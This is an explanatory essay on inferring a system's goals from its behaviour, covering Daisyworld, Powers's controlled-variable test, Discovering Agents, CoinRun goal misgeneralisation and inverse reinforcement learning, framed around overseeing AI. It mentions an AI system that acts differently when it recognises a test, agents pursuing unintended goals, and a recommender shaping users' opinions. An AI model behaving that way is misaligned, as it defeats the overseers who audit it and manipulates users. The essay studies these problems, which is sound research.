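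People argue about body weight partly because they don't fully know the mechanism. The same problem arises with Daisyworld, a model planet that Andrew Watson and James Lovelock published in 1983, even though we know every part of it. Watson and Lovelock built it to answer critics who thought that living things could regulate a planet's temperature only with some kind of foresight.

Black and white daisies grow on a grey planet whose sun slowly brightens. Black daisies absorb more light and are warmer than their surroundings, while white daisies reflect more and are cooler. Both grow best at 22.5 degrees Celsius and stop growing below 5 or above 40. When the sun is dim, black daisies spread and warm the planet. As the sun brightens, white daisies replace them and cool the planet.

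Both colours die at the same rate and compete for the same bare ground, so they can coexist steadily only if they grow at the same rate. Growth falls off equally on either side of 22.5 degrees, so the black patches must be as far above that temperature as the white patches are below it. With the original model's settings, the patches differ by about 10 degrees, which puts them at about 27.5 and 17.5. If A is the fraction of sunlight that the planet reflects, its average temperature is then roughly

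T = 32.5 − 20A.

The sun can brighten by about 80 per cent while both colours of daisy survive. Over that range, the planet's albedo, A, rises from about 0.33 to 0.67, and its temperature falls from about 26°C to 19°C. A bare planet would have warmed from about 5°C to 51°C.

No part of Daisyworld measures the planet's temperature or stores a target for it. The daisies only grow faster or slower depending on how warm they are. A distant astronomer might still infer that the planet has a thermostat set to about 22 degrees. The planet does cool slightly as its sun brightens, which is a clue that it has no thermostat, because an ordinary one would not overcorrect.

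Daisyworld also meets the conditions proposed for excluding the marble. Sunlight keeps it far from equilibrium, and if plants have interests, as Bedau believes, its steady temperature is good for the daisies. As long as the daisies survived, the astronomer could even make good predictions by supposing that the planet aims to stay near 22 degrees. But the astronomer would be wrong to conclude that some part of the planet holds that aim, and to expect the planet to try something else once the daisies had died.

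### Bottle caps and optimising systems

AI safety researchers encountered the equilibrium problem while trying to define optimisation. In *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*, Filan worries that developers might train a neural network to score well on some measure without realising that the network itself has begun searching for ways to achieve something else. A definition of an optimiser might help them notice.

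Under one common type of definition, a system optimises a quantity if that quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were absent or doing something random. A bottle cap passes, because far more water stays in a bottle with a cap than without one. Filan concedes that some definitions can exclude the cap, since it is simpler to describe it as a rigid object than as an optimiser. His liver is a better counterexample because it is complicated. Without it, he would die and stop earning money, but it would be odd to say that it is optimising his bank balance.

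The definition can also miss real optimisers, as Filan argues in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. Suppose a thermostat keeps a room warm, and an identical spare would switch on if it failed. Removing the thermostat would not change the room's temperature, even though the thermostat was controlling it.

Filan concluded that a good definition should refer to a system's internal workings, ideally so that people could identify an optimiser without running it. In a later review of the essay, Filan reported knowing of no definition that did this. Dovetail, a group that studies the theory of agents, distinguishes agents from a ball rolling into a valley by saying that agents are "trying" to make changes. That matches what most people think, but an observer still needs a way to test whether a system is trying.

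In 2020, Alex Flint defined an optimising system by its behaviour alone. Such a system tends to move from a broad range of starting arrangements towards a much smaller set of target arrangements, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it. The bottle cap does not meet this definition, because it only keeps the water where it already was, and a drop that gets out does not return. Nor does a satellite, because a push leaves it in a new orbit. A growing tree and a ball in a valley both meet it.

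Like Babcock and McShea, Flint accepts that the ball qualifies and distinguishes systems by degree, but his degrees depend partly on how many kinds of disturbance a system can overcome. He compares a ball rolling down a valley with the same ball accompanied by a robot whose goal is to get it to the bottom. An observer who only nudged the ball might see no difference between the two cases. If the observer put a barrier across the slope, the first ball would stop behind it, while a capable robot would lift the second one over.

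## Can disturbing a system reveal its goal?

The barrier in Flint's example works because the observer disturbs the ball instead of waiting to see where it ends up. Waiting is least useful when a system never reaches its goal. Persistence and plasticity both concern an outcome that the system reaches or at least approaches, so a system that always fails provides very little evidence of its goal.

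In 1959, the philosopher Israel Scheffler raised a problem for the feedback theory, using the example of people who search for the Holy Grail or the philosopher's stone. As Lee and McShea explain, these people have a goal, but the theory requires the object they seek to send back signals that correct their course, and an object that doesn't exist can't do that. The philosopher Douglas Ehring later objected that Nagel's definition excludes impossible goals, because it requires a system to be capable of finding some combination of states that achieves the goal. Yet mathematicians spent centuries trying to square the circle with ruler and compass, which is impossible.

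The machine that chases a light and overshoots further with every swing has a real target but never settles on it. Tugby asks what distinguishes it from a machine with no goal. Someone who has seen similar machines succeed can make a good guess, but this doesn't help with a new kind of system.

Scheffler also described a cat crouching in front of a mousehole from which nothing emerges. The cat may be hoping for a mouse, but its crouching fits other goals too, such as catching a bird. The obvious way to tell these goals apart is to ask what the cat would do if a mouse appeared. Philosophers call the answer a counterfactual because it describes what would happen under conditions that do not hold. An experimenter can sometimes create those conditions, for instance by releasing a mouse from the hole.

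### How a test can hide a goal

Suppose we define "the cat is trying to catch a mouse" as "the cat would persistently pursue and catch a mouse if one appeared". Tugby argues that definitions like this face the same counterexamples as definitions of dispositions. A disposition is a tendency to do something under particular conditions, as a fragile glass tends to break when someone drops it.

Sometimes the test removes the disposition it is meant to detect. The philosopher C. B. Martin imagined a live electric wire connected to a device that cuts the power the instant anything touches the wire. The wire is live, but no current will flow into whatever touches it. In Tugby's example, a cat is waiting for a mouse, but its owner offers it salmon just as the mouse appears, and the cat loses interest in the mouse. In an older example, a person sets out to unlock a door but would give up on seeing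 how forbidding the lock looks.

David Lewis tried to repair the definition of dispositions by requiring the object to keep the relevant internal properties until the test is over. A similar condition would require the cat to stay in the same state of mind until it had caught the mouse. This deals with the salmon case, but an observer who can't see inside the cat has no direct way to check the condition.

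It also doesn't cover masking, in which the disposition survives but something outside the object stops it from showing. A large enough pile of uranium tends to start a chain reaction, but boron rods will prevent one by absorbing neutrons, without changing the uranium. Similarly, a hawk may keep missing its prey because the prey casts confusing shadows.

Tests can also suggest a disposition that isn't there. Lewis described a styrofoam dish that makes an irritating noise when struck, and the noise provokes a neighbour into tearing the dish apart. The dish would break if struck, but it isn't fragile. Scheffler's cat would likewise go after a bowl of cream if one appeared, but it wasn't crouching at the mousehole to get cream.

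It is hard to define goal-directedness by saying that the cat would catch the mouse if no obstacle got in the way. Nobody can list every possible obstacle, and if an obstacle is anything that stops the cat, the definition becomes trivial. Tugby therefore explores the view that goal-directedness is a real property that explains what a system would do under various conditions. Tugby does not claim to have proved that every counterfactual definition fails.

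These counterexamples matter less to an overseer than to a philosopher, because a test can be useful despite exceptions, any one of which would refute a definition. The overseer can also repeat the test without the salmon, or in better light. Repetition helps much less when the test itself changes the behaviour, as it might with an AI system that recognises a test.

### Powers's test for the controlled variable

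The American control theorist William Powers developed a more systematic way of disturbing a system. He held that organisms control what they sense rather than what they do. A driver in a gusty wind moves the steering wheel irregularly, while the car's position in its lane hardly changes. To infer the driver's goal, an observer should therefore look for something that stays steady when the wind would be expected to change it.

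Powers called such a quantity a controlled variable. In a magazine article for computer hobbyists, Powers (1979), in *The Nature of Robots*, gave a test for finding one. In slightly condensed form, the tester should:

1. Guess a variable that the system may be controlling.
2. Disturb it by various amounts and in various directions.
3. Predict what the disturbances would do if nothing were controlling the variable.
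4. Measure what they actually do, and reject the guess if the prediction was about right.
5. If the effect is much smaller than predicted, find out what is opposing the disturbance and check that it does so systematically.
6. Find out how the system senses the variable, and block it. Control should disappear.

If a guess fails, the tester can try another.

In Powers's example, a tester pushes a life-sized statue, expecting it to tilt, but it hardly does. An iron rod may be propping it up, in which case the prediction failed because it left out the rod. But suppose the base tilts the other way by just enough to cancel each push, and wires run from motors in the base to a black box nearby. The tester finds a photocell facing the statue and covers it. This turns on the floodlights, but the statue still resists. The tester then finds strain gauges in the base that detect where the statue's weight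 bears down. Once the tester disconnects them, a push tilts the statue. The system was controlling the position of that weight, which is related to the statue's angle but distinct from it.

The test handles a marble in a bowl better than the measures of persistence and plasticity do. Gravity and the shape of the bowl are enough to predict that the marble will roll back, so the result matches the prediction and the tester rejects the guess at step 4. But the tester has to know enough about the bowl to make that prediction. With an unfamiliar system, the tester may be unable to predict what would happen without control, and could easily mistake a hidden iron rod for a goal.

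An observer can sometimes block a system's senses without opening it up, as the researchers did when they hid the sky from dung beetles. But tracing the motors and wires requires access to the mechanism. An observer without that access can therefore carry out much of Powers's test, though not necessarily all of it.

### What is the person with the handle doing?

In *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, Powers (1978) reported trying the test on people. Each person watched four short bars of light, or cursors, drift up and down a screen under separate random disturbances. Moving a handle pushed the first and third cursors one way and the second and fourth the other. Powers asked the person to choose one cursor and hold it still.

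For each cursor, Powers calculated how much its position would have varied if the handle's movements had been unrelated to the disturbances, and compared this with how much it did vary. The score was 0 if the two were equal and negative if the cursor varied less than expected. The cursor the person had chosen typically scored between −4 and −9. The others scored between −1 and +1 in short runs and close to 0 in runs of ten minutes. Covering the chosen cursor with cardboard stopped the person from controlling it, whereas covering the others had no effect.

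Powers then asked people to hold some other aspect of the display constant, without saying which. Most were baffled at first, but eventually realised they could, for example, keep two cursors level with each other or three in a straight line. The display contained at least 16 quantities that a person could hold steady, although only one at a time.

Suppose a person is keeping two of the four cursors level with each other. Both cursors would wander up and down together, so a tester who checked each cursor separately could conclude that the person was controlling nothing. Powers's test can confirm or reject a guess about what is being controlled, but the tester has to come up with the guess. Lee and McShea's scores had the same problem. It is likely to be worse with an AI system, which might be controlling something that no person would think of measuring.

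Looking for correlations in a record of someone's behaviour is also a poor way to generate guesses about their goal. The correlation between the handle's position and the cursor the person was controlling was normally below 0.1, while the handle's correlation with the cursors they were ignoring ranged from 0 to 0.8. The handle's correlation with the disturbance to the controlled cursor was above 0.99, even though the person could see the disturbance only through its effect on that cursor.

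These figures make sense if the person is good at the task. To keep the cursor still, they have to move the handle so that it mirrors the disturbance almost exactly, which leaves only small, irregular movements of the cursor. But an analyst looking for the cause of the person's behaviour would probably choose the disturbance and discard the cursor as irrelevant.

In *When causation does not imply correlation*, Kennaway (2015) argues that this is a general feature of control systems. Many methods for inferring causes from data assume faithfulness, which means roughly that causally connected variables will also be statistically connected. A control system breaks this assumption when it works as intended, and changing the system's parameters does not remove the problem. Kennaway concludes that no method that requires faithfulness will work on such systems. An overseer who has only logs of a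 system's past behaviour should therefore be wary of ruling out a goal because the system's actions show no correlation with it.

Powers also warned that a regular response to a disturbance may reveal little about the system's mechanism. The better a system controls something, the less its responses reveal about how it does so. When a bird turns its head to follow a bug, its head turns exactly as far as the bug moves across its view. Any system that kept the bug's image in the same place on the retina would have to turn by that amount, so this apparent law of bird behaviour reveals little about the bird's mechanism. In another experiment, Powers programmed the computer so that the handle's effect on the cursor was no longer proportional to the handle's movement. People changed their handle movements to compensate, and most noticed nothing different.

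### Separating two variables

One well-chosen disturbance can reveal more about a system's goal than many repetitions of another. Suppose a tester wants to know what a car's cruise control holds steady. On a level road in top gear, the car travels at 100 kilometres per hour and the engine turns at 2,000 revolutions per minute (rpm); these figures are invented for illustration. Speed and engine rpm rise and fall together in that gear, so the system could be controlling either.

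Before driving up a hill, the tester calculates that the car would slow to 80 km/h and the engine to 1,600 rpm if the throttle stayed where it was. Instead, the throttle opens, and the car slows only to 99 km/h and the engine to 1,980 rpm. Each changes by a twentieth of the expected amount, so both look controlled. Driving up more hills in top gear won't show which one the system is controlling, because in a fixed gear the two change in proportion.

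Back on a level road, the tester locks the gearbox in a lower gear, in which 100 km/h requires 2,500 rpm. With a fixed throttle, the car would settle at 90 km/h and 2,250 rpm. The two guesses now lead to different predictions.

| Disturbance | Quantity | Without control | If the system controls road speed | If it controls engine speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill, top gear | Road speed | 80 km/h | 99 km/h | 99 km/h |
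| Hill, top gear | Engine speed | 1,600 rpm | 1,980 rpm | 1,980 rpm |
| Level road, lower gear | Road speed | 90 km/h | 100 km/h | 80 km/h |
| Level road, lower gear | Engine speed | 2,250 rpm | 2,500 rpm | 2,000 rpm |

Suppose the car settles at 100 km/h and 2,500 rpm. Engine speed has changed by 500 rpm, twice as much as it would have without control, so the tester can reject the guess that the system is holding engine speed constant.

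The cruise control may be sensing how fast the wheels turn rather than road speed, since the two have matched in every trial so far. If the tester fits tyres with a circumference 10 per cent smaller, the wheels will keep turning at the old rate and the car will slow to 90 km/h, although its speedometer will still show 100. A tester who did not think of changing the tyres would still believe that the system controlled road speed. Towing a noisemaker behind a ship was a similar test for the acoustic torpedo, because it separated the noise from the ship.

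The size of the disturbance also matters. As with the body's water balance, the system can compensate only within a certain range, and on a very steep hill the car would slow down even at full throttle. A very gentle slope might have an effect too small to measure, so it is safest to try disturbances of several sizes.

### Changing what actions lead to

Another approach is to change the consequences of a system's actions and see whether it starts acting differently. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea to define an agent. Roughly, an agent is a system that would adapt its policy (the rule for what it does in each situation) if its actions affected the world differently.

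Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy. It moves the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. There is cheese in the right-hand square with probability 0.9, and otherwise in the left-hand one. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7.

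A mouse has a 0.3 chance of getting cheese if it goes left and a better chance if it goes right. A mouse that wants cheese will therefore go right, but so will a mouse that likes the right-hand square or has a habit of turning right.

The experimenters can now move the cheese so that it is usually on the left. A mouse that wants cheese will learn to go left. They can also put the cheese back on the right and make the floor so slippery that the mouse slides the opposite way three times out of four. The best choice is then to go left so as to slide right, which a mouse with only a habit of turning right would be unlikely to do.

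But a mouse that liked the right-hand square for its own sake would respond to the ice in the same way. Kenton and colleagues propose separating ends from means by removing the link between the two. Suppose the mouse now has the same chance of getting cheese wherever it ends up. If it wanted only the cheese, changes in the ice should no longer affect its choice. If they still do, it probably cares about where it ends up.

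This definition excludes systems that produce an outcome by accident. A rock may be the right size to block a pipe, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. A marble in a bowl would keep rolling to the bottom no matter what happened there.

More surprisingly, Kenton and colleagues' definition excludes a thermostat. If someone rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. Yet the thermostat would pass Powers's test, because it senses the temperature and opposes disturbances to it. Powers's test identifies a quantity that a system holds steady, whereas Kenton and colleagues ask whether the system would find another way to reach an outcome if its usual actions stopped working. An overseer may care about both, but the second is more worrying in a system that someone is trying to restrain.

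Kenton and colleagues add that the thermostat does count as an agent when considered together with the process that created it, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewired heater. They say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which training rewards some actions over others. Once training ends, the policy is fixed, and only retraining would adapt it to new consequences. The distinction is less clear for modern language models, because one may change its plan without retraining when a user tells it that a tool now works differently.

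Including the training process in the analysis can change whether a system is judged safe. In 2021, Tom Everitt and colleagues proposed a recommender system that would choose content to maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user, not the user's actual clicks. They argued that the system would then have no incentive to change the user's opinions. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton and colleagues, including Everitt, reply that developers commonly build such models from data on past users. If people began to react differently to the content, the data would change, and so would the model and the recommendations. The system as a whole would therefore adapt to how its content influences people. Kenton and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the system is influencing people in a goal-directed way.

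They also prove that a procedure based on these experiments correctly identifies the agents in a system, along with their decisions and goals. The proof assumes that every agent always chooses the best policy available to it, and that experimenters can make each variable depend on its causes in any way they like. Few real experiments come close to meeting these conditions. The agent must also be able to find out about each change. If the experimenters moved the cheese in a single trial, after the mouse had finished learning, the mouse would go right as usual, and they might wrongly conclude that it did not want cheese.

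Even with perfect experiments, the procedure can give the wrong answer if two agents share a goal. Kenton and colleagues find that when a robot helps a person achieve what the person wants, the procedure treats the two as one agent. The result also depends on which variables the experimenters include. If they recorded the mouse's choices and position but left out the cheese, the procedure would identify the mouse's position as its goal.

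## How many different goals fit the same behaviour?

Scheffler called the puzzle of the cat at the mousehole the difficulty of multiple goals. Tugby describes it as a problem of underdetermination, which means the evidence fits two or more incompatible hypotheses equally well.

Scheffler was thinking of goals that a system fails to reach, but several goals can also fit the behaviour of a system that succeeds. A cat that catches a mouse every night may be hungry, enjoy the chase or be collecting presents for its owner. If the owner always takes the mouse away before the cat can eat it, the cat's behaviour will look much the same in all three cases.

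### The agent that ran past the coin

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past pits and monsters to reach a coin at the far right. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an AI agent to play it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it only for reaching the coin, and the agent became good at the game. In 2022, they reported that when they moved the coin to random places, the agent usually ran past it to the right-hand end of the level, avoiding the obstacles as skilfully as before.

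During training, an agent trying to reach the coin and an agent trying to reach the end of the level would have taken the same actions and earned the same rewards, so watching more of the ordinary levels could not have shown which goal the agent had. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something its developers did not intend. The agent missed the coin less often when the team had placed it at random in some of the training levels.

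Moving the coin ruled out one hypothesis but left several others. The agent might be trying to reach the wall at the end, or to get as far right as it can, or it might just move right whenever nothing is in the way. To distinguish these, an experimenter would need to make other changes, such as ending the level on the left.

The same team trained another agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It mostly went to the gem, as if it was looking for the colour rather than the shape. In 2023, Karolis Ramanauskas and Özgür Şimşek trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of this maze. They concluded that the agents had learned to detect the target through one of the image's colour channels, and that the choice of channel was arbitrary. Yellow on a screen is a mixture of red and green, so an agent that relied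 on the green channel would ignore a red line.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek also found that an agent's preference could change when they repeated the training and changed only the random seed, the number that determines the chance events in a training run. Two agents can therefore have the same training, behave alike throughout it and still end up with different goals.

### Working back from a controller to its cost

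Control engineers encountered a similar ambiguity in the 1960s. An engineer usually starts with an objective to minimise, such as the sum of penalties for being off course and for using fuel, and finds the controller that minimises it. In *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, Bellman and Kalaba (1963) asked the reverse question of which objectives would make a given policy optimal, and found methods for some simple cases. A year later, Rudolf Kalman gave a complete analysis for linear systems with a single control input and quadratic objectives, which add up squares and products of the system's variables.

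Suppose a one-kilogram trolley rolls without friction along a straight track. Let x be its position relative to a mark, v its velocity and u the force that a controller applies to it. One possible controller is

u = −x − 2v.

This pushes the trolley back towards the mark and also slows it down. It is the best possible controller for someone who wants to minimise the total, over the whole run, of

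x² + 2v² + u².

But it is also the best controller for minimising the total of x² + 2v² + u² + 2xv. The extra term, 2xv, does not affect which controller is best, although it looks like an additional aim because it penalises the trolley for moving away from the mark and rewards it for moving back. The term is the rate at which x² changes, so if the trolley starts 3 metres from the mark and ends up at it, the term adds up to −9 however the trolley gets there.

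Behaviour can also rule out a whole family of costs. The controller u = −x − v also brings the trolley to rest at the mark, but with more swinging back and forth. The only quadratic costs that fit this controller reward the trolley for going fast. An observer who is sure that nobody would want that can conclude that the controller isn't minimising a quadratic cost. This conclusion can't be extended to all costs, because every controller minimises some cost, such as one that penalises any action other than the one the controller takes.

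### Rewards that fit any policy

Reinforcement learning is a way to find the policy that collects the most reward under a given reward function, which is a numerical score for states or actions. Inverse reinforcement learning is used to infer the reward function from observed behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who introduced the first algorithms for this in 2000, began by assuming that the observed policy is optimal. A reward function then fits if, in every state, the agent's action leads to at least as much future reward as any other action would.

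A reward of zero everywhere passes this test for every policy, because every action leads to a total of 0 and so none is better than the one the agent took. Ng and Russell dealt with this by favouring simpler rewards and rewards under which the agent's actions beat the alternatives by a wide margin. These preferences produce an answer, but the analyst has to supply them.

Even if we exclude trivial rewards, many others remain. In 1999, Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell studied a change called reward shaping:

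R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here R is the original reward for moving from state s to state s′, and Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

A small example shows why shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. A delivery robot at a depot can take a letter straight to a customer for 5 points, or fetch a parcel from a warehouse and deliver that for 10. From the warehouse, it can also return to the depot empty-handed. Any delivery ends the task.

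Let the discount factor γ be 0.9. From the depot, the letter is worth 5 points and the parcel is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the robot should fetch the parcel. Now let the potential Φ be 4 at the depot, 10 at the warehouse and 0 at the customer.

| Move | R | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | R′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot to customer | 5 | 0 − 4 = −4 | 1 |
| Depot to warehouse | 0 | 9 − 4 = 5 | 5 |
| Warehouse to customer | 10 | 0 − 10 = −10 | 0 |
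| Warehouse to depot | 0 | 3.6 − 10 = −6.4 | −6.4 |

Under R′, the letter is worth 1 point and the parcel 5 + 0.9 × 0 = 5, so fetching the parcel is still better by 4 points. At the warehouse, delivering the parcel is worth 0, while going back to the depot and starting again is worth −6.4 + 0.9 × 5 = −1.9, so the robot should still deliver. Shaping has taken 4 points from each option at the depot and 10 from each option at the warehouse, so the order of the options at each place is unchanged. The robot gains the value of Φ when it arrives at a place and loses it again on leaving, so only the value at its starting point affects the total.

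Someone who saw only R′ would probably think that the robot's goal was to visit the warehouse, because R′ gives no reward for delivering the parcel. Yet R and R′ lead to the same best policy, and would still do so if the roads changed. An overseer can therefore use either one to predict what an optimal robot will do, but could easily be misled by reading the reward function to find out the robot's goal.

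### Designing environments to identify a goal

Confusing the goal of reaching a coin with the goal of reaching the end of a level harms predictions, unlike the ambiguity that comes from shaping. In 2016, Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed that an experimenter can remove this harmful kind of ambiguity by choosing the environments in which to watch an agent.

Suppose a mouse gets a reward of 0 from an empty box, 1 from a box with cheese and some unknown amount r from a box with a seed. The experimenter builds two doors. One always leads to the seed, and the other leads to the cheese with probability p and otherwise to the empty box. A mouse that makes the best choice will take the seed if r is greater than p.

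If the mouse takes the seed when p is 0.5, r must be at least 0.5, so the experimenter can try 0.75 next. Each trial halves the range in which r can lie, so after ten trials the experimenter knows r to within about a thousandth. The values 0 and 1 are arbitrary, because multiplying all the rewards by a positive number or adding a constant to them would not change the mouse's choices. Amin and Singh proved that, if the experimenter can create any environment with a fixed set of states and actions, a small number of experiments will identify the reward function, apart from such changes.

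This result is much more encouraging than those for a single environment, but it relies on strong assumptions. The agent has to know the odds in each new environment and always choose the best action, and its goal has to stay the same throughout. Rewards can depend only on which state the agent is in, which excludes shaping. The experimenter also has to list the states correctly. In the maze experiment, a list that included yellow lines and yellow gems but not colour channels could have missed what the agents were responding to.

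Amin and Singh also considered experimenters who can only choose from a fixed set of environments. They found that choosing the most informative remaining experiment each time works nearly as well as the best possible plan. An auditor of an AI system is usually similarly limited to a set of test environments, with no guarantee that any of them will distinguish between two particular goals.

### When the agent makes mistakes

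Few agents always choose the best action, so an observer needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how a reward leads to behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) analyses how much ambiguity about the reward the most common models leave. One model assumes that the agent is optimal. Another, called Boltzmann rationality, assumes that the agent chooses better actions more often but sometimes chooses worse ones. A third assumes that the agent balances seeking reward against keeping its choices random.

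An agent that makes mistakes can reveal more about its goal than a perfect one. If an optimal agent always takes route A, the observer learns only that A is at least as good as B and C. But suppose a Boltzmann-rational agent takes A 60 per cent of the time, B 30 per cent and C 10 per cent. In this model, the odds between two actions depend exponentially on the difference in their values, so the observer can calculate that A is better than B by ln(60/30), or about 0.69, and B is better than C by ln(30/10), or about 1.10, in units that depend on how noisy the agent is. Under both noisy models, the only remaining ambiguity comes from shaping and from changes that leave each action's expected reward the same, while the optimal model leaves considerably more ambiguity.

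But these calculations depend on an accurate model of how preferences lead to behaviour. Most methods assume that people discount future rewards at a constant rate and are indifferent to risk, although psychologists have found otherwise. Skalse and Abate point out that a complete account of how human preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science. Some error in the model is therefore unavoidable, and in the standard noisy models even a very small error can produce a large error in the inferred reward.

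Suppose an agent slightly prefers going left and would do so 50.5 per cent of the time, but a slight habit of turning right reduces this to 49.5 per cent. An observer whose model leaves out the habit concludes that the agent prefers going right. The model was off by one percentage point, but the inferred goal is the opposite of the real one. A capable system trained on that inferred reward would always go right.

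An error in the assumed discount rate can also mislead. Suppose a person chooses 1 point today over 12 points in 50 days. If they discount the future by 5 per cent a day, the 12 points are worth only about 0.92 to them now, so they prefer the 1 point. An observer who assumed a rate of 1 per cent a day would conclude that the later reward was worth at most 1.65 points before discounting, when it was worth 12.

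In simulations that Skalse and Abate cite, errors of this kind shrank as the behavioural model became more accurate. They also cite evidence that mistakes about which options an agent had can be catastrophic. For example, if an AI agent had no way to ask for permission, an auditor who believed it could have asked might infer that it preferred to act without permission.

### A competent agent or a perverse one

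Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) show, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, that an observer trying to learn both an agent's goal and its shortcomings can't separate the two from behaviour alone. They divide an agent into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into a policy and includes any biases. They assume that the observer already knows the agent's whole policy, so watching the agent for longer cannot help.

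Consider a chess player who wins nearly every game. At least four pairs of planner and reward fit the player's moves exactly.

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Chooses good moves for getting what it wants | Winning |
| Chooses those moves that a good planner would choose for the opposite aim | Losing |
| Makes these particular moves whatever the reward | None |
| Takes whichever move has the highest immediate reward | 1 point for each move the player actually makes, 0 for any other |

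The second player wants to lose and is systematically wrong about how to do it. This sounds absurd, but Occam's razor, the usual rule of favouring the simplest explanation that fits, doesn't exclude it. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and its reward. A programmer can turn the first player into the second just by reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner reverse it back. This adds very little to the program, so the two descriptions are almost equally simple.

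Describing the third and fourth players takes little more than describing the moves themselves. Every pair that fits must contain enough information to generate those moves, so no pair can be much simpler than these two. Mindermann and Armstrong argue that the sensible explanation of human behaviour is more complex, because it has to specify exactly how people are irrational. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human goals would need many details like this.

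Mindermann and Armstrong prove the result about reversed signs for any reasonable programming language, but their claim about human complexity is a conjecture. The conjecture also seems less relevant to a chess program, which might consist of a short search procedure and a reward for winning. The sensible explanation of such a program could be about as simple as any other, but the opposite explanation would still be about equally simple.

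Amin and Singh's experiments cannot distinguish the competent player from the perverse one, because they assume an optimal agent. Both players would make the same choices in every environment an experimenter could build. To prefer one explanation, the observer needs what Mindermann and Armstrong call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about rewards or planners that observation cannot supply. People can agree about one another's preferences because they share many such assumptions. An overseer might similarly assume that a trained system is competent because its training rewarded results, but this relies on knowledge of the system's origins that the overseer cannot get from its behaviour.

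With preferences, the choice between explanations matters as soon as someone acts on it, even if the explanations always make the same predictions. An assistant who thought the chess player wanted to lose would try to help them lose. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post by one of the paper's authors, compares such explanations to general relativity and a rival theory that makes all the same predictions. It concedes that either theory would work equally well for forecasting.

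Which goal a system has also matters if the system changes. Suppose a weak chess player loses most games, and an observer can't tell whether they are trying to win and playing badly or are good at losing on purpose. If a coach corrects mistakes in the player's planning, a player who was trying to win will start to win, while one who was trying to lose will keep losing. The same uncertainty matters for AI systems because developers often train them further.

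### Predicting an agent whose beliefs are unknown

Even when we know a competent system's goal, it may surprise us in a new environment, like the hibernating bear, because we don't know what it believes. Bellot and colleagues calculate how much an observer can predict in this case.

They assume that an AI system has a world model, which describes how the variables in its environment affect one another, and that it chooses the decision with the highest expected utility according to that model. The system is also grounded, meaning that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions in the original environment are correct. The observer can measure the utility, Y, which lies between 0 and 1, and knows the effects of every available decision in that environment, but doesn't need to know how the system works inside.

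Bellot and colleagues call a system weakly predictable in a new situation if the observer can rule out at least one decision, because it would be worse than some alternative under every world model that fits the data. The system is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. With only two decisions, weak and strong predictability are the same.

The main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments for a disease. Blood pressure, Z, also affects the outcome. Patients fall into five equally common types, but the observer can't tell which type anyone is. The treatments have the following effects in the original environment.

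| Patient type | Blood pressure | Healthy after treatment 0? | Healthy after treatment 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Z = 1 | No | Yes |
| 2 | Z = 0 | No | Yes |
| 3 | Z = 0 | Yes | No |
| 4 | Z = 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | Z = 0 | No | No |

The hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which sets everyone's blood pressure to Z = 1. Nothing changes for types 1 and 4, who already had that blood pressure. But nobody has seen how types 2, 3 and 5 respond to either treatment when Z is 1.

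Bellot and colleagues give two world models that both fit everything in the table. In the first, treatment 0 will now make only 20 per cent of patients healthy and treatment 1 will make 80 per cent healthy, so a system with this model would choose treatment 1. In the second, the figures are 80 per cent for treatment 0 and 40 per cent for treatment 1, so the system would choose treatment 0. The observer cannot know which model the AI has learned.

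Theorem 1 gives the exact condition for ruling out a decision d\* when someone sets a variable to a value z. For some other decision d, the lowest expected utility that d could have must be higher than the highest that d\* could have. Let c be any further information about the case, such as the patient's age. Among the cases in which the system took decision d, let q be the fraction with z, p the fraction with both z and c, and m the average utility when both are present. Let q′, p′ and m′ be the same quantities for d\*. The condition is

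mp / (p + 1 − q) − (m′p′ + 1 − q′) / (p′ + 1 − q′) > 0.

The term before the minus sign is the worst case for d, and the one after it is the best case for d\*.

In the medical example there is no further information, so p equals q, both denominators equal 1 and the condition becomes

mp − (m′p′ + 1 − p′) > 0.

Since Y is 1 for a healthy patient and 0 otherwise, mp is the fraction of patients who have Z = 1 and become healthy after treatment d. The observer knows what happens to the 40 per cent of patients who already had Z = 1, but must allow for d helping none of the other 60 per cent and d\* helping them all. The only patients treatment 1 is certain to help are types 1 and 4, so its worst case is 0.4. The only patients treatment 0 is certain to help are type 4, but it might also help the 60 per cent, so its best case is 0.8. The difference is −0.4, so the observer can't rule out treatment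 0.

The reverse comparison gives a worst case of 0.2 for treatment 0 and a best case of 1 for treatment 1, a difference of −0.8, so the observer can't rule out treatment 1 either. Given the data, the AI might believe that treatment 1 is up to 0.4 worse or up to 0.8 better than treatment 0. Without any data, the range would have been from −1 to 1.

Weaker assumptions give looser limits. When Bellot and colleagues allowed the AI's beliefs about the original environment to be slightly wrong, the limits fell from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.55 and −0.88. If someone tells the AI that blood pressure now works differently but not how, both limits fall to −1 and the observer can't rule anything out.

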